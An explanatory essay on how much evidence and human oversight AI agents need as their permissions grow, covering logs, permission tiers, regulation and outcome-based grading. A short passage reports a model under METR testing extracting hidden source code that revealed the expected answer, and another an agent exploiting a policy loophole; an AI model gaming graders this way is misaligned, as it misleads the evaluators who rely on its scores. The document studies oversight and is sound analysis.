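# Evidence and oversight requirements for AI agents as their action capabilities grow

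## What AI agents do and what can be recorded about them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of program that writes a chatbot's answers. A person reads each of a chatbot's answers and decides what to do about it, but an agent may itself edit files, send messages, draft clinical orders or run laboratory equipment. An error can therefore alter a patient's record or a customer's bank balance before anyone has checked the agent's output. Hospitals, laboratories and companies that want to use agents must decide how much evidence they need before they let one act, and how closely to supervise it when it does.

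The idea of an AI agent is older than language models. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, traces it to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 described intelligent agents in terms of autonomy, reactivity, proactiveness and social ability. Language models added a flexible way to turn an ordinary request into a series of steps and pick a tool for each one. A tool is any function the agent can call, from a calculator to a robotic arm.

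### The loop, and the software around it

A language model on its own produces only text. When an agent "books a flight", the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, and a separate program called the harness carries out the request (some sources call all or part of the harness a scaffold). According to Ahn, the harness runs the tool, collects the result and inserts it into the text from which the model produces its next step. The harness also keeps the records and holds the permissions, meaning the authority to take a given kind of action with or without a person's approval. A request has no effect if the harness refuses it. An agent's action space is everything it is technically able and permitted to do in a given deployment.

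A change to an airline booking is small enough to follow all the way through, and researchers use it as a standard test. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. They gave the agent a written company policy and 13 tools, six of which change the database, and had a second language model play the customer. Suppose that a customer with a basic-economy ticket for Friday wants to fly on Saturday instead. (The rule about basic economy below comes from their test; the other details are invented.)

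1. **Goal.** The harness gives the model the airline's policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. **Plan.** The model writes that it needs the customer's details and the type of ticket before it can change anything.
3. **Tool call.** The model emits a request for `get_user_details` with the customer's ID filled in. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The harness checks that the agent may use this tool and runs it against the database.
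4. **Observation.** The customer's record comes back, and the harness adds it to the model's text. Another call brings up the reservation, which is basic economy.
5. **Revision.** The policy does not allow changes to basic-economy flights, so the first plan is dead. The model proposes to cancel and rebook instead, and the customer agrees.
6. **Round again.** The agent calls `search_direct_flight` for Saturday, cancels the old reservation, and calls `book_reservation` with the flight, the passenger, the payment card and the number of bags to charge for. Then it writes a confirmation.

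The last call moves money, and the simulated airline only partly protects its customers at that step. Yao and colleagues built some rules into the tools, so a payment ID that does not belong to the customer produces an error. They left other rules to the agent. For example, the free baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, and the agent has to enter the number of paid bags itself. The tool accepts that number even if it is wrong.

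### One booking, two ways of getting there

Two runs of this task can end with the same seat on the same Saturday flight at the same net price, even if the agent makes a mistake in one of them. In run A, the agent enters zero paid bags, which is correct for this customer, and the card covers the fare. In run B, it enters two, and the harness charges the customer $100 too much. A few steps later, the model's output cites the baggage allowance, and further calls correct the booking and refund the $100.

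An outcome score is a grade for the final result alone, such as pass or fail. A grader that looks at the reservation and the net price will pass both runs. A grader that also compares payment records will find a charge and a refund in run B that should not be there, and fail it. So the verdict on run B turns on which parts of the final state somebody chose to compare. Yao and colleagues chose a strict version. Their grader compares the whole final database with the single correct one, and separately checks whether the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed. The score is the product of the two checks:

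*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output), where each factor is 0 or 1.

An agent that fails either check scores zero, so a refunded charge goes undetected only if the database keeps no trace of it. Yao and colleagues concede that a full score might be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent could return an order without the explicit confirmation the policy requires and still leave the database in the correct final state. The pass-or-fail comparison remains in the test's successor, τ²-bench, which *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses for its airline experiments.

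The log is the record of the agent's inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs; some sources call it a trace or a transcript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide it into what the agent had before it started (instructions, tools, settings), the loop with its tool calls and error messages, and the final submission and its grading. The log of run B would contain the call with two paid bags, the charge and the refund. A process audit is an examination of the log to judge how the agent reached the result and whether each step was acceptable.

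Agents have made wrong charges of this kind in tests. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, ran 14 models through 50 of the τ-bench airline tasks. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it found that agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. The customers were simulated, and the finding does not show how often this happens in a live booking system. A pass-or-fail score also hides differences between failed runs. In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, one coding agent fails because of a small syntax error and another because it deletes an entire branch of the project, but both receive the same score.

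Assembling a complete log takes some work because the model's instructions may come partly from the test, partly from the harness and partly from the company that supplies the model. Kirgis and colleagues note that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can be hard when the boundaries between these sources blur.

Provenance is the recorded chain from a claim or action back to the data, tool call, source or person it came from. Someone looking into the $100 charge will want to know where the bag count of two came from. The customer may have mentioned two suitcases, the membership record may have been out of date, or the model may have produced the number with no basis. A log lists events in order, so a reviewer who finds a membership lookup followed by a charge still has to guess whether the lookup led to the charge. Provenance would tie the bag count to a particular record, policy clause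 and customer message. Ahn recommends logging tool calls and their parameters along with citations and retrieved sources, partly for this reason.

The same question applies to Run A, although nothing went wrong there. The agent may have entered zero because it had checked the customer's membership, or because zero was the first number the model produced. The booking is correct either way, but if the agent didn't check, the next customer, who does owe for a bag, gets the wrong bill.

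### Who can step in, and when

Oversight is supervision by people or systems able to notice a failure and stop, correct or reverse it. An operator can set limits beforehand, such as having the harness refuse any charge above the price the customer has seen. It can require approval, so that a person consents to a specific action before the harness carries it out. It can use live monitoring, in which a person or another program watches the tool calls as they happen and can halt the run. It can also use audits, in which a reviewer reads the log of a finished run and corrects what can still be corrected. Each method is only as good as the person or system doing the checking. An audit also depends on reversibility, which is how fully, quickly and cheaply an action can be undone. For example, an airline can refund $100 the same day, but it cannot unsend a message that gave a passenger's itinerary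 to a stranger.

The same model with the same tools can run under any mixture of these. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's autonomy depends on how the system is configured, not on which tools it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings that allow or block particular tools and require the user to review riskier ones, such as fetching data from websites. It also has a mode named `dangerously-skip-permissions`. Operators seem to have been fairly cautious so far. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

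### How far action has grown

Tools for agents, by contrast, have shifted towards action. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human checkers agreed with 81% of these labels. Between the protocol's release in November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65%. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

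These are shares of downloads. Only 36% of published tools take actions, but users download those far more than the rest. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since an agent may never call an installed tool. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, the small programs that bundle the tools, and had to count each installation as one use of every tool in the bundle. Software development and other IT work made up about 90% of server downloads. The trend therefore mostly reflects programmers equipping their agents, often perhaps just to try something out, and is weak evidence about hospitals or banks.

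A second shift in the same data matters more for supervision, I would argue on its behalf, than the headline number.

General-purpose tools, such as control of a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of these general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. An operator can forbid a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, but a browser can do whatever the websites it reaches allow, so the agent's possible actions are hard to list, let alone limit. The number of servers able to execute payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, by Stein's count.

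Agents can also complete longer tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The horizon therefore measures difficulty rather than how long an agent works alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The 2026 figures are less reliable. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

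METR has since brought in longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a title that ends "and are getting harder to measure". Citing a report in The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is second-hand and best taken as approximate. The gains are uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in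 March, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Some of the difficulty in measuring AI agents comes from their own behaviour. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. An outcome score is the same whether an agent does the task as intended or satisfies the grader with a shortcut like this.

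If an airline's agent can only look up flights, the airline can tolerate a bad answer because a person still makes the booking. Once the agent can charge a card, a wrong bag count costs a customer money. Several schemes rank agents by what they may do, which requires a judgment about how much more evidence and supervision each added permission should call for. Another question is whether a high enough rate of correct bookings is sufficient evidence, or whether someone must also examine the charges along the way and trace where the numbers came from.

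## The view that evidence and oversight should follow what an agent may do

Ahn writes that "agent evaluation should follow the action space." On this view, an agent that can do more needs more evidence behind it and closer oversight. Proponents start with what the agent is permitted to do in a particular deployment, then decide which tests it needs. A hospital would therefore need more evidence to let an agent send prescriptions than to let the same agent summarise articles.

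Ahn applies the principle to four cases. A chatbot that summarises literature may need only citation checks and an expert's review. An agent that runs clinical calculators (formulas that estimate, for example, stroke risk from a patient's measurements) can also pick the wrong formula or enter the wrong number, and the answer will look as precise as a correct one, so testers must check which tool it chose and what it entered. For clinical decision support, where the agent helps a clinician choose a diagnosis or treatment, Ahn wants tests of the whole workflow, monitoring for harmful output, and a clinician who is accountable for the decision. A laboratory agent handles physical materials and equipment, so Ahn asks for biosafety controls, approval before execution, and full provenance for every experimental action.

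The four cases are only partly ordered by permission. The first three agents are all allowed only to produce text for someone to read, and they differ mainly in how close that text comes to a decision about a patient. Elsewhere Ahn draws the line more strictly by permission, distinguishing an agent that chooses among approved calculators from one that writes orders or messages patients, and an agent that proposes the next experiment from one that may buy the reagents and run it.

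### Why the permission counts for more than the model

Ahn argues that an agent's risk depends more on what it may do than on whether it uses a language model. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (2026) similarly sorts uses into tiers by clinical consequence, "not by model branding or technical sophistication". Drug dosing and ventilator settings are in the top tier because a mistake there may be irreversible.

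Some rough arithmetic shows why. The expected harm from an agent is about

*H* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *N* is the number of actions, *e* is the share that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong actions that someone catches in time, and *h* is the average harm of one that gets through. A better model mostly lowers *e*. Permissions largely determine the other three.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent drafts 1,000 prescription renewals and 2% are wrong. If a doctor reviews each one and catches 90% of the errors, two errors reach patients. If the agent sends the renewals itself and only the pharmacist can catch errors, catching half, ten errors reach patients. To get back to two, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.4%, and showing a rate that low takes many more test cases.

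Severity and reversibility both affect *h*. A wrong dose takes only a phone call to fix if the pharmacy cancels it within the hour, but a patient who takes it for a month may lose a kidney. Reach and speed raise *N*, since an agent connected to every clinic in a region can repeat a mistake hundreds of times in a morning. Speed also lowers *c*, because people have less time to intercept an error. An important limitation of the formula is that it treats errors as independent. An agent that misreads one dosing rule will get the dose wrong for every patient on that drug at once.

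### What an agent can do and what it may do

A model's ability to compose a valid prescription is harmless in a deployment where the harness has no connection to a pharmacy. A second agent might hold working pharmacy credentials and be restrained only by a line in its prompt telling it not to use them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes controls built into a system's structure or rules from controls in the prompt. The prompt states the operator's wishes, but the second agent can still submit prescriptions, and its testers should assume that it eventually will.

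IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is small if the agent's tools reach only a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and larger if they can change the organisation's systems or outside services. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue its goal.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make nearly the same distinction between autonomy and the power to act. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day in the background with nobody watching, so it has high autonomy but very little power to act. Another agent may have many tools but stop to consult its user before using them. Like Stein, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something the developer chooses, and they also separate it from capability.

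### Three ways of ranking agents

Rankings of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulation now relies on. Current schemes for agents rank different things.

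Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, sort agents' tasks into four tiers by the highest plausible harm in the intended workflow if the agent is wrong. R0 covers administrative work, where errors mainly cause delays, privacy breaches or compliance trouble. R1 covers information for patients. R2 covers clinical decision support, which can lead to harm even when a clinician signs off, and R3 covers direct interventions and time-critical actions. Xu and colleagues then cross these tiers with a second scale, for autonomy, and list minimum controls for each. At A0 the agent only suggests, at A1 it drafts for sign-off, at A2 it executes behind gates such as rule checks or human authorisation, and at A3 it executes autonomously.

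The scale from Feng and colleagues describes the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator, who plans and calls on the agent for help. At L2 the two collaborate, and the user can take over at any time. At L3 the agent leads and consults the user for preferences and expertise. At L4 the user is an approver, who steps in when the agent is stuck or proposes a consequential action. At L5 the user can only observe or press an emergency off-switch.

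Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by running it on test tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it reaches a chosen success rate. This method is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because a stronger model will need less help and so receive a higher level, whatever its designer intended.

IT-Online describes a scheme that the research and advisory firm Gartner published in May 2026. It defines four levels of permissions for agents: observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. Observing agents can only read. Advising agents can also produce drafts but have no write access. At the third level, a person approves every action, and at the fourth, people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

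### One renewal agent under three schemes

A family practice might want an agent to handle repeat prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets. At first the agent reads the record and suggests whether to renew. Later it drafts the prescription, then submits it after a doctor approves, and finally submits it on its own. The schemes' definitions would place the agent at each stage roughly as follows.

| What the agent does | Xu and colleagues | Gartner | Feng and colleagues |
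|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | A0 | Level 2 | L1 |
| Drafts the whole prescription | A1 | Level 2 | L4 |
| Submits after approval | A2 | Level 3 | L4 |
| Submits alone | A3 | Level 4 | L5, or L4 if it refers unclear cases to a doctor |

Gartner's grouping and the user-role scale differ most on drafting. Gartner groups drafting with suggesting, since the agent still can't change anything. The user-role scale places it closer to submitting after approval, because in both cases the doctor approves or rejects a finished decision. Gartner's grouping is better for deciding which credentials to give the agent, but the user's role is probably a better guide to how carefully the doctor will read the draft.

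The last row is also unsettled. If the agent sends routine renewals by itself and asks a doctor about the rest, Gartner would call it autonomous, with people reviewing exceptions. Xu and colleagues could reasonably call it A2, since the agent takes bounded actions and needs authorisation for sensitive ones. The risk tier is arguable too. Renewing a blood-pressure tablet is rarely urgent, which suggests R2 throughout, but an unreviewed prescription comes close to a direct intervention, which would make it R3.

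Rankings by harm and by autonomy differ more outside the clinic room. An agent that books appointments with nobody watching ranks at the top of the autonomy scales but at R0 for harm. The controls that Xu and colleagues list for autonomous execution cover only R2 and R3, so they leave out this ordinary kind of agent.

### What the renewal agent must show at each step

While the agent only suggests, the practice can test it on old requests. Testers would check whether it found the current dose, the allergies and the latest kidney test, and count omissions as well as false statements. The doctor still decides and writes the prescription. For agents at this stage, Xu and colleagues want each claim traceable to its evidence, a plain statement of uncertainty, and a log. In the renewal case, "last kidney test 14 months ago" should link to the test. A confident suggestion can still anchor the doctor's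 judgement, a risk Gartner identifies at its advisory level.

Drafting prescriptions calls for a check of every field (drug, strength, quantity and instructions) and a silent trial. In the trial, the agent drafts prescriptions for live requests, nobody uses the drafts, and the practice compares them with what its doctors prescribed. Ahn lists silent trials among the studies that clinical agents need before they influence care. Once the practice uses the drafts, a doctor must sign each one, the screen must make drafts look different from approved prescriptions, and the system should keep every edit.

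When the harness starts to send approved prescriptions, some of the evidence must be about this software rather than the model. The practice needs to know that the harness sends nothing without approval, sends exactly the version the doctor saw, and doesn't send a prescription twice if the connection drops. Suitable controls at this step include limiting access to one pharmacy function, blocking doses above a maximum, and agreeing on a way to cancel. The practice should also monitor its doctors, because one who approves 200 renewals at three seconds each is not reviewing them. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond.

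Before the agent submits anything alone, the practice would want a record of how many proposals doctors rejected or changed during the supervised period, and how many of those would have hurt someone. That record would not distinguish a wrong prescription that a doctor carelessly approved from a correct one, so a second doctor should review a random sample without seeing the first doctor's verdict.

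The permission should be narrow, perhaps covering ten named drugs for stable patients with recent tests, and should apply to only a small share of requests at first. For A3, Xu and colleagues add live monitoring with a way to stop the agent immediately, complete action logs, regular safety evaluation and incident reporting. They found no fully autonomous deployment among the healthcare systems they reviewed.

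### What the law and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act contains a version of this view. It imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

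Article 14 has no levels like A0 to A3. Its only numerical requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities.

*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, summarises Article 12 as a duty to automatically log events relevant to risk. Henri Sirkkavaara, who wrote the post and promotes an open-source tool for supervising agents, argues that in practice a company needs tamper-evident records that link each action to the agent, the decision to allow it and the evidence for that decision. This is one developer's reading, and it goes well beyond the logging duty described in the post.

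These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. Xu and colleagues note that software that informs treatment may count as a medical device in Europe, so the renewal agent would probably have until the later date.

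How to test for compliance is also an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight works. For the renewal agent, testers could use a checklist to confirm that the screen has an approve button. In a trial, they would insert wrong doses into some of the drafts and count how many the doctors stopped.

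Singapore's framework is guidance, and is more specific about agents. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework's risk factors include the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions and the agent's autonomy. It recommends human approval at checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that approval still works. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale, so it emphasizes the choice of checkpoints.

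The United States has begun with technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, and CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists its three pillars: work in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) mentions a request for information on security and a concept paper on identity and authorisation, with comment deadlines in March and April. Identity matters because a pharmacy's system, for example, can't enforce a permission unless it can identify the agent making a request and whoever that agent is acting for.

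### Harmless permissions that combine

Permissions that look safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Sirkkavaara's example is an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each call would pass a reasonable safety test by itself, but the three in sequence are a classic pattern of data theft. The renewal agent could do something similar by accident. It may read the whole record and text patients about their tablets, so it could text a diagnosis to a phone that a patient shares with family.

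Testers can't try every combination of tool calls. The simulated airline in τ-bench has 13 tools, which allows 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, sequences of six calls, not counting differences in their inputs.

Remy Wehrung, replying to Sirkkavaara on the forum, defends the view well by asking why anyone granted those three permissions together. An agent's action space includes whatever it can do by combining its tools, so whoever approves the permissions has to judge them as a set, and can often remove the dangerous one. For example, the practice could let the renewal agent send three fixed messages and no free text.

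Sirkkavaara answers that outsiders can't check such a justification without seeing what the agent did with its permissions. The post proposes deciding whether to allow each consequential action, refuse it or pass it to a person, with a recorded reason and a risk estimate that includes its uncertainty. But such a gate would have to consider earlier calls, because scoring each call alone would repeat the original mistake. The two writers eventually agree that an operator needs both the justification beforehand and the evidence afterwards.

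### Permissions that change after the test

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Because a test result describes an agent only as it was when tested, the certificate would hold only for a given model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that can alter a database, the certificate would lapse until the issuing body had reviewed the agent again, though a minor update could go through faster.

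Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, see the same weakness in medical regulation, which developed around stable products with a defined use. The US Food and Drug Administration now has a procedure for AI devices that change after authorisation. Yang and colleagues consider it better suited to planned, bounded changes than to unexpected shifts in behaviour caused by revisions to the underlying model.

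Monitoring only an agent's permissions would miss some changes. A supplier can replace the model behind the renewal agent, which changes its error rate but none of its permissions. The action space of an agent with a web browser grows whenever a website adds a button, even though nobody has edited the agent. Retesting after each change is workable for an agent with four fixed tools, but for a browser agent it would never end. That is a fair reason to avoid giving a browser to an agent that needs only one pharmacy function.

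### Levels without a record of harm

Very little data on harm supports these schemes. Xu and colleagues describe their tiers as a practical way to organise oversight, not as a regulatory classification. Of the 223 studies in their survey, 103 relied mainly on benchmarks and 38 on simulations, while only six were pilot deployments and six were prospective studies with real patients. They had no autonomous deployments to learn from, so their controls for the autonomous level are informed guesses.

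*Large language models in healthcare* (2026) sets out its own three risk tiers and presents its requirements for the highest tier as proposals until they are validated in practice. It reports that 89% of the studies it reviewed were based on benchmarks or simulations. Even the E0 to E3 tiers in *AI agents in clinical practice* (2026) grade the kind of study behind an agent, not the harm the agent has done.

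Calibrating the controls would require data such as the number of harmful errors per 10,000 renewals at each level, with and without each control. Until someone collects that data, an operator could make controls too strict or too loose. Gartner warns that heavy controls on simple agents slow work and lead staff to build their own agents outside the rules, while light controls on autonomous agents make accidents more likely. It also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after an incident, but IT-Online's account of the prediction includes no supporting data.

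Defenders of the view can reply that they don't need incident data to rank agents correctly, because an agent that can do everything another can, and more, has a worst case at least as bad. This argument works only when the action spaces are nested, as they would be if each step of the renewal agent kept the old powers and added one. Often neither agent can do everything the other can. For example, one practice might let an agent renew ten mild drugs alone, and another might have an agent draft opioid prescriptions for a doctor with forty seconds per patient. The first agent ranks higher on all the autonomy scales, but the second may well be more dangerous. To find out, the practices would have to measure how often each agent is wrong and how often the hurried doctor notices.

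## The view that measured results are enough

A practice that has counted an agent's errors and knows their consequences may feel it has all the evidence it needs. On this view, an operator can rely on an agent without studying how it works if its results on realistic tasks are right often enough and harmful results are rare enough. Kirgis and colleagues, who argue against the view, sum it up as "a win is a win". Its supporters hold that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected method has still shown it can succeed, and that evaluators should not dictate the method.

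### Grading the final state

In the airline example, a booking agent can tell the customer that it has booked a seat on Saturday's flight, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. A final-state grader checks the database and ignores the agent's account of its work, so claiming a booking it never made doesn't improve the agent's score.

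Anthropic advises developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Its engineers had found that tests requiring specific tool calls in a set order break too easily, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not anticipate. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice about coding agents on complex tasks. It still suggests checking the steps, but more loosely, for example by having a second language model judge whether they solved the problem "successfully and safely".

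The grader in *T1-Bench* (2026) is much stricter about how the agent reaches the result. It passes a conversation only if the agent makes every tool call in a reference solution with the right inputs, and the outputs match exactly. An agent that learned the customer's ticket type from a different tool could book the right seat and still fail.

Grading by final state doesn't remove this problem entirely. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a τ²-bench task and used it to get the customer a better result than the designers had planned. The model failed the task because τ²-bench grades by final state, which lets an agent take any route but requires it to reach the expected end state. A real airline might also object to the model's solution, since a loophole that helps the customer may defeat the purpose of the policy. Anyone who wants a grader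 to measure what users want must therefore first decide whether the user is the customer or the airline.

A more practical argument is that measuring results is faster and cheaper than reading logs. A program can compare two databases almost instantly and get the same result every time, whereas people reading logs are slow and get tired. Language models can do the reading, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the objection that paying a leading model to read million-token logs several times can be prohibitively expensive, and that an evaluator on a fixed budget might learn more from extra tasks. They reply that a close reading of a few logs is worth more than additional runs. That seems right for a new test with an unproven grader, but less obviously right for an old test that has already been run many times.

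Final-state grading also makes it easy to compare agents that work in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench partly because it grades agents by comparing databases, which doesn't require subjective judgement.

In practice, Anthropic holds a milder version of this view. Its engineers don't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the logs, because a failed run may mean that the agent made a mistake or that the grader rejected a valid solution. They read logs mainly to find out whether the grader works, and once it does, they rely mostly on the score.

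### Counting costly actions as results

The obvious counterexample to this view is run B, where a wrong charge was later refunded. Defenders of outcome scoring can answer that the wrong charge is itself a result, which a grader can find in the payment records without anyone reading the log.

In Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, the grader checks, among other things, that the support ticket is resolved, the refund was processed, the agent verified the customer's identity, and the refund was no more than $100.

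An operator can also assign a dollar value to each kind of result. Suppose a completed booking is worth $20 to the airline and a wrong charge costs it $150 in staff time and lost goodwill. Agent X completes 95% of bookings and makes a wrong charge in 10% of conversations. Agent Y completes 85% and makes a wrong charge in 1%. X is worth 0.95 × $20 − 0.10 × $150 = $4 per conversation, and Y is worth 0.85 × $20 − 0.01 × $150 = $15.50, so Y is worth more to the airline even though a ranking by completed bookings alone would put X first.

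This works for harms that somebody anticipated and that change the final state. An agent that reads the wrong passenger's record leaves the database unchanged. To catch that, the grader has to check the tool calls, as Anthropic's sample test does for the identity check. Checking tool calls is already a simple process audit.

### When watching makes an expert worse

Economics offers a different argument for judging results alone. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an employer who hires an expert whose ability neither of them knows. The expert receives a private hint about the state of the world and chooses an action, which succeeds if it fits that state. The expert cares only about reputation, meaning the employer's belief that the expert is able.

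In Prat's worked example, half of all experts are able, and two states of the world, boom and slump, are equally likely. An able expert always recognises a coming boom, but gets a hint no better than a coin toss before a slump. A poor expert's hint is no better than a coin toss in either case.

If the employer sees only whether the bet succeeded, the expert does best by following the hint. Able experts are then right three-quarters of the time and poor ones half the time, so the bet succeeds 5/8 of the time on average. Success raises the employer's belief in the expert's ability from 1/2 to 3/5, and failure lowers it to 1/3.

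Now let the employer see the bet as well. If experts went on following their hints, the employer's belief that a given expert is able would be:

| The expert bets on | A boom comes | A slump comes |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Slump | 0 | 1/2 |

An able expert never misses a boom, so anyone who bets on a slump and gets a boom must be a poor one. Betting on a boom is never worse for the expert's reputation and sometimes much better. Experts will therefore bet on a boom even when their hints point to a slump. Because they ignore their hints, the success rate falls to 1/2, and the employer can no longer tell able experts from poor ones.

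The result depends on one hint indicating high ability in the expert much more strongly than the other. If able experts also recognised slumps fairly well, mistaking them for booms at most a quarter of the time, they would still bet honestly when watched, and the employer would gain by watching. Prat also assumes that the employer can't write a contract tying pay to what it observes. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that when it can, more information about an employee's conduct never hurts the employer. The real-world evidence is suggestive at best. Prat cites a finding that American pension funds, whose sponsors watch them closely, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns.

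Career concerns don't apply to a deployed model whose weights (the numbers set in training) no longer change, so just reading its logs doesn't create this incentive. The argument does apply when somebody rewards the agent for how its steps look. For example, a developer might train the model on reviewers' ratings of each step, or a hospital might choose between agents by how conventional their logs seem. Either practice would favour familiar steps over unusual ones that work better.

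Even then, the parallel is loose, because the employer in Prat's paper never sees the hint, while an agent's log contains the records and tool results it received. A reviewer who finds an odd booking can often look up the policy clause or customer message that prompted it. The argument is strongest for knowledge that can't be logged, such as a pattern the model learned in training but can't describe.

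Prat's employer could promise not to look at what the expert did, but that promise is hard to keep because the employer always gains by looking once the expert has acted. An AI developer can instead keep full logs for safety reviews and leave them out of the training score. Prat also finds that experts conform less when the consequences of their actions are visible, because an expert who ignores a good hint is more likely to be found out. On that reasoning, rewarding an agent's steps is riskiest where results come late, as with a medical treatment that may take years to assess, rather than a flight booking that is confirmed within minutes.

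### Succeeding every time

An average score can make an agent that works alone look more reliable than it is. Programmers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. This suits someone who can generate five versions of a program and keep the one that works. But an agent changing a customer's flight gets one attempt, and the airline needs it to succeed for the next customer too. In 2024, Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks.

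For a task with success rate *s*, pass^k is *s* to the power *k*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding on all five of five attempts, which is its pass^5, and a 99.999% chance of succeeding on at least one, which is its pass@5.

Testers have to estimate this from a limited number of runs. If *c* out of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

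pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, that is 56/252, or about 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, an estimate that is too high on average.

Two agents with the same average can have very different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at every task has a pass^5 of 59%, while one that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has a pass^5 of 90%. The second agent is easier to manage because the operator can find the tasks it always fails and give those tasks to a person.

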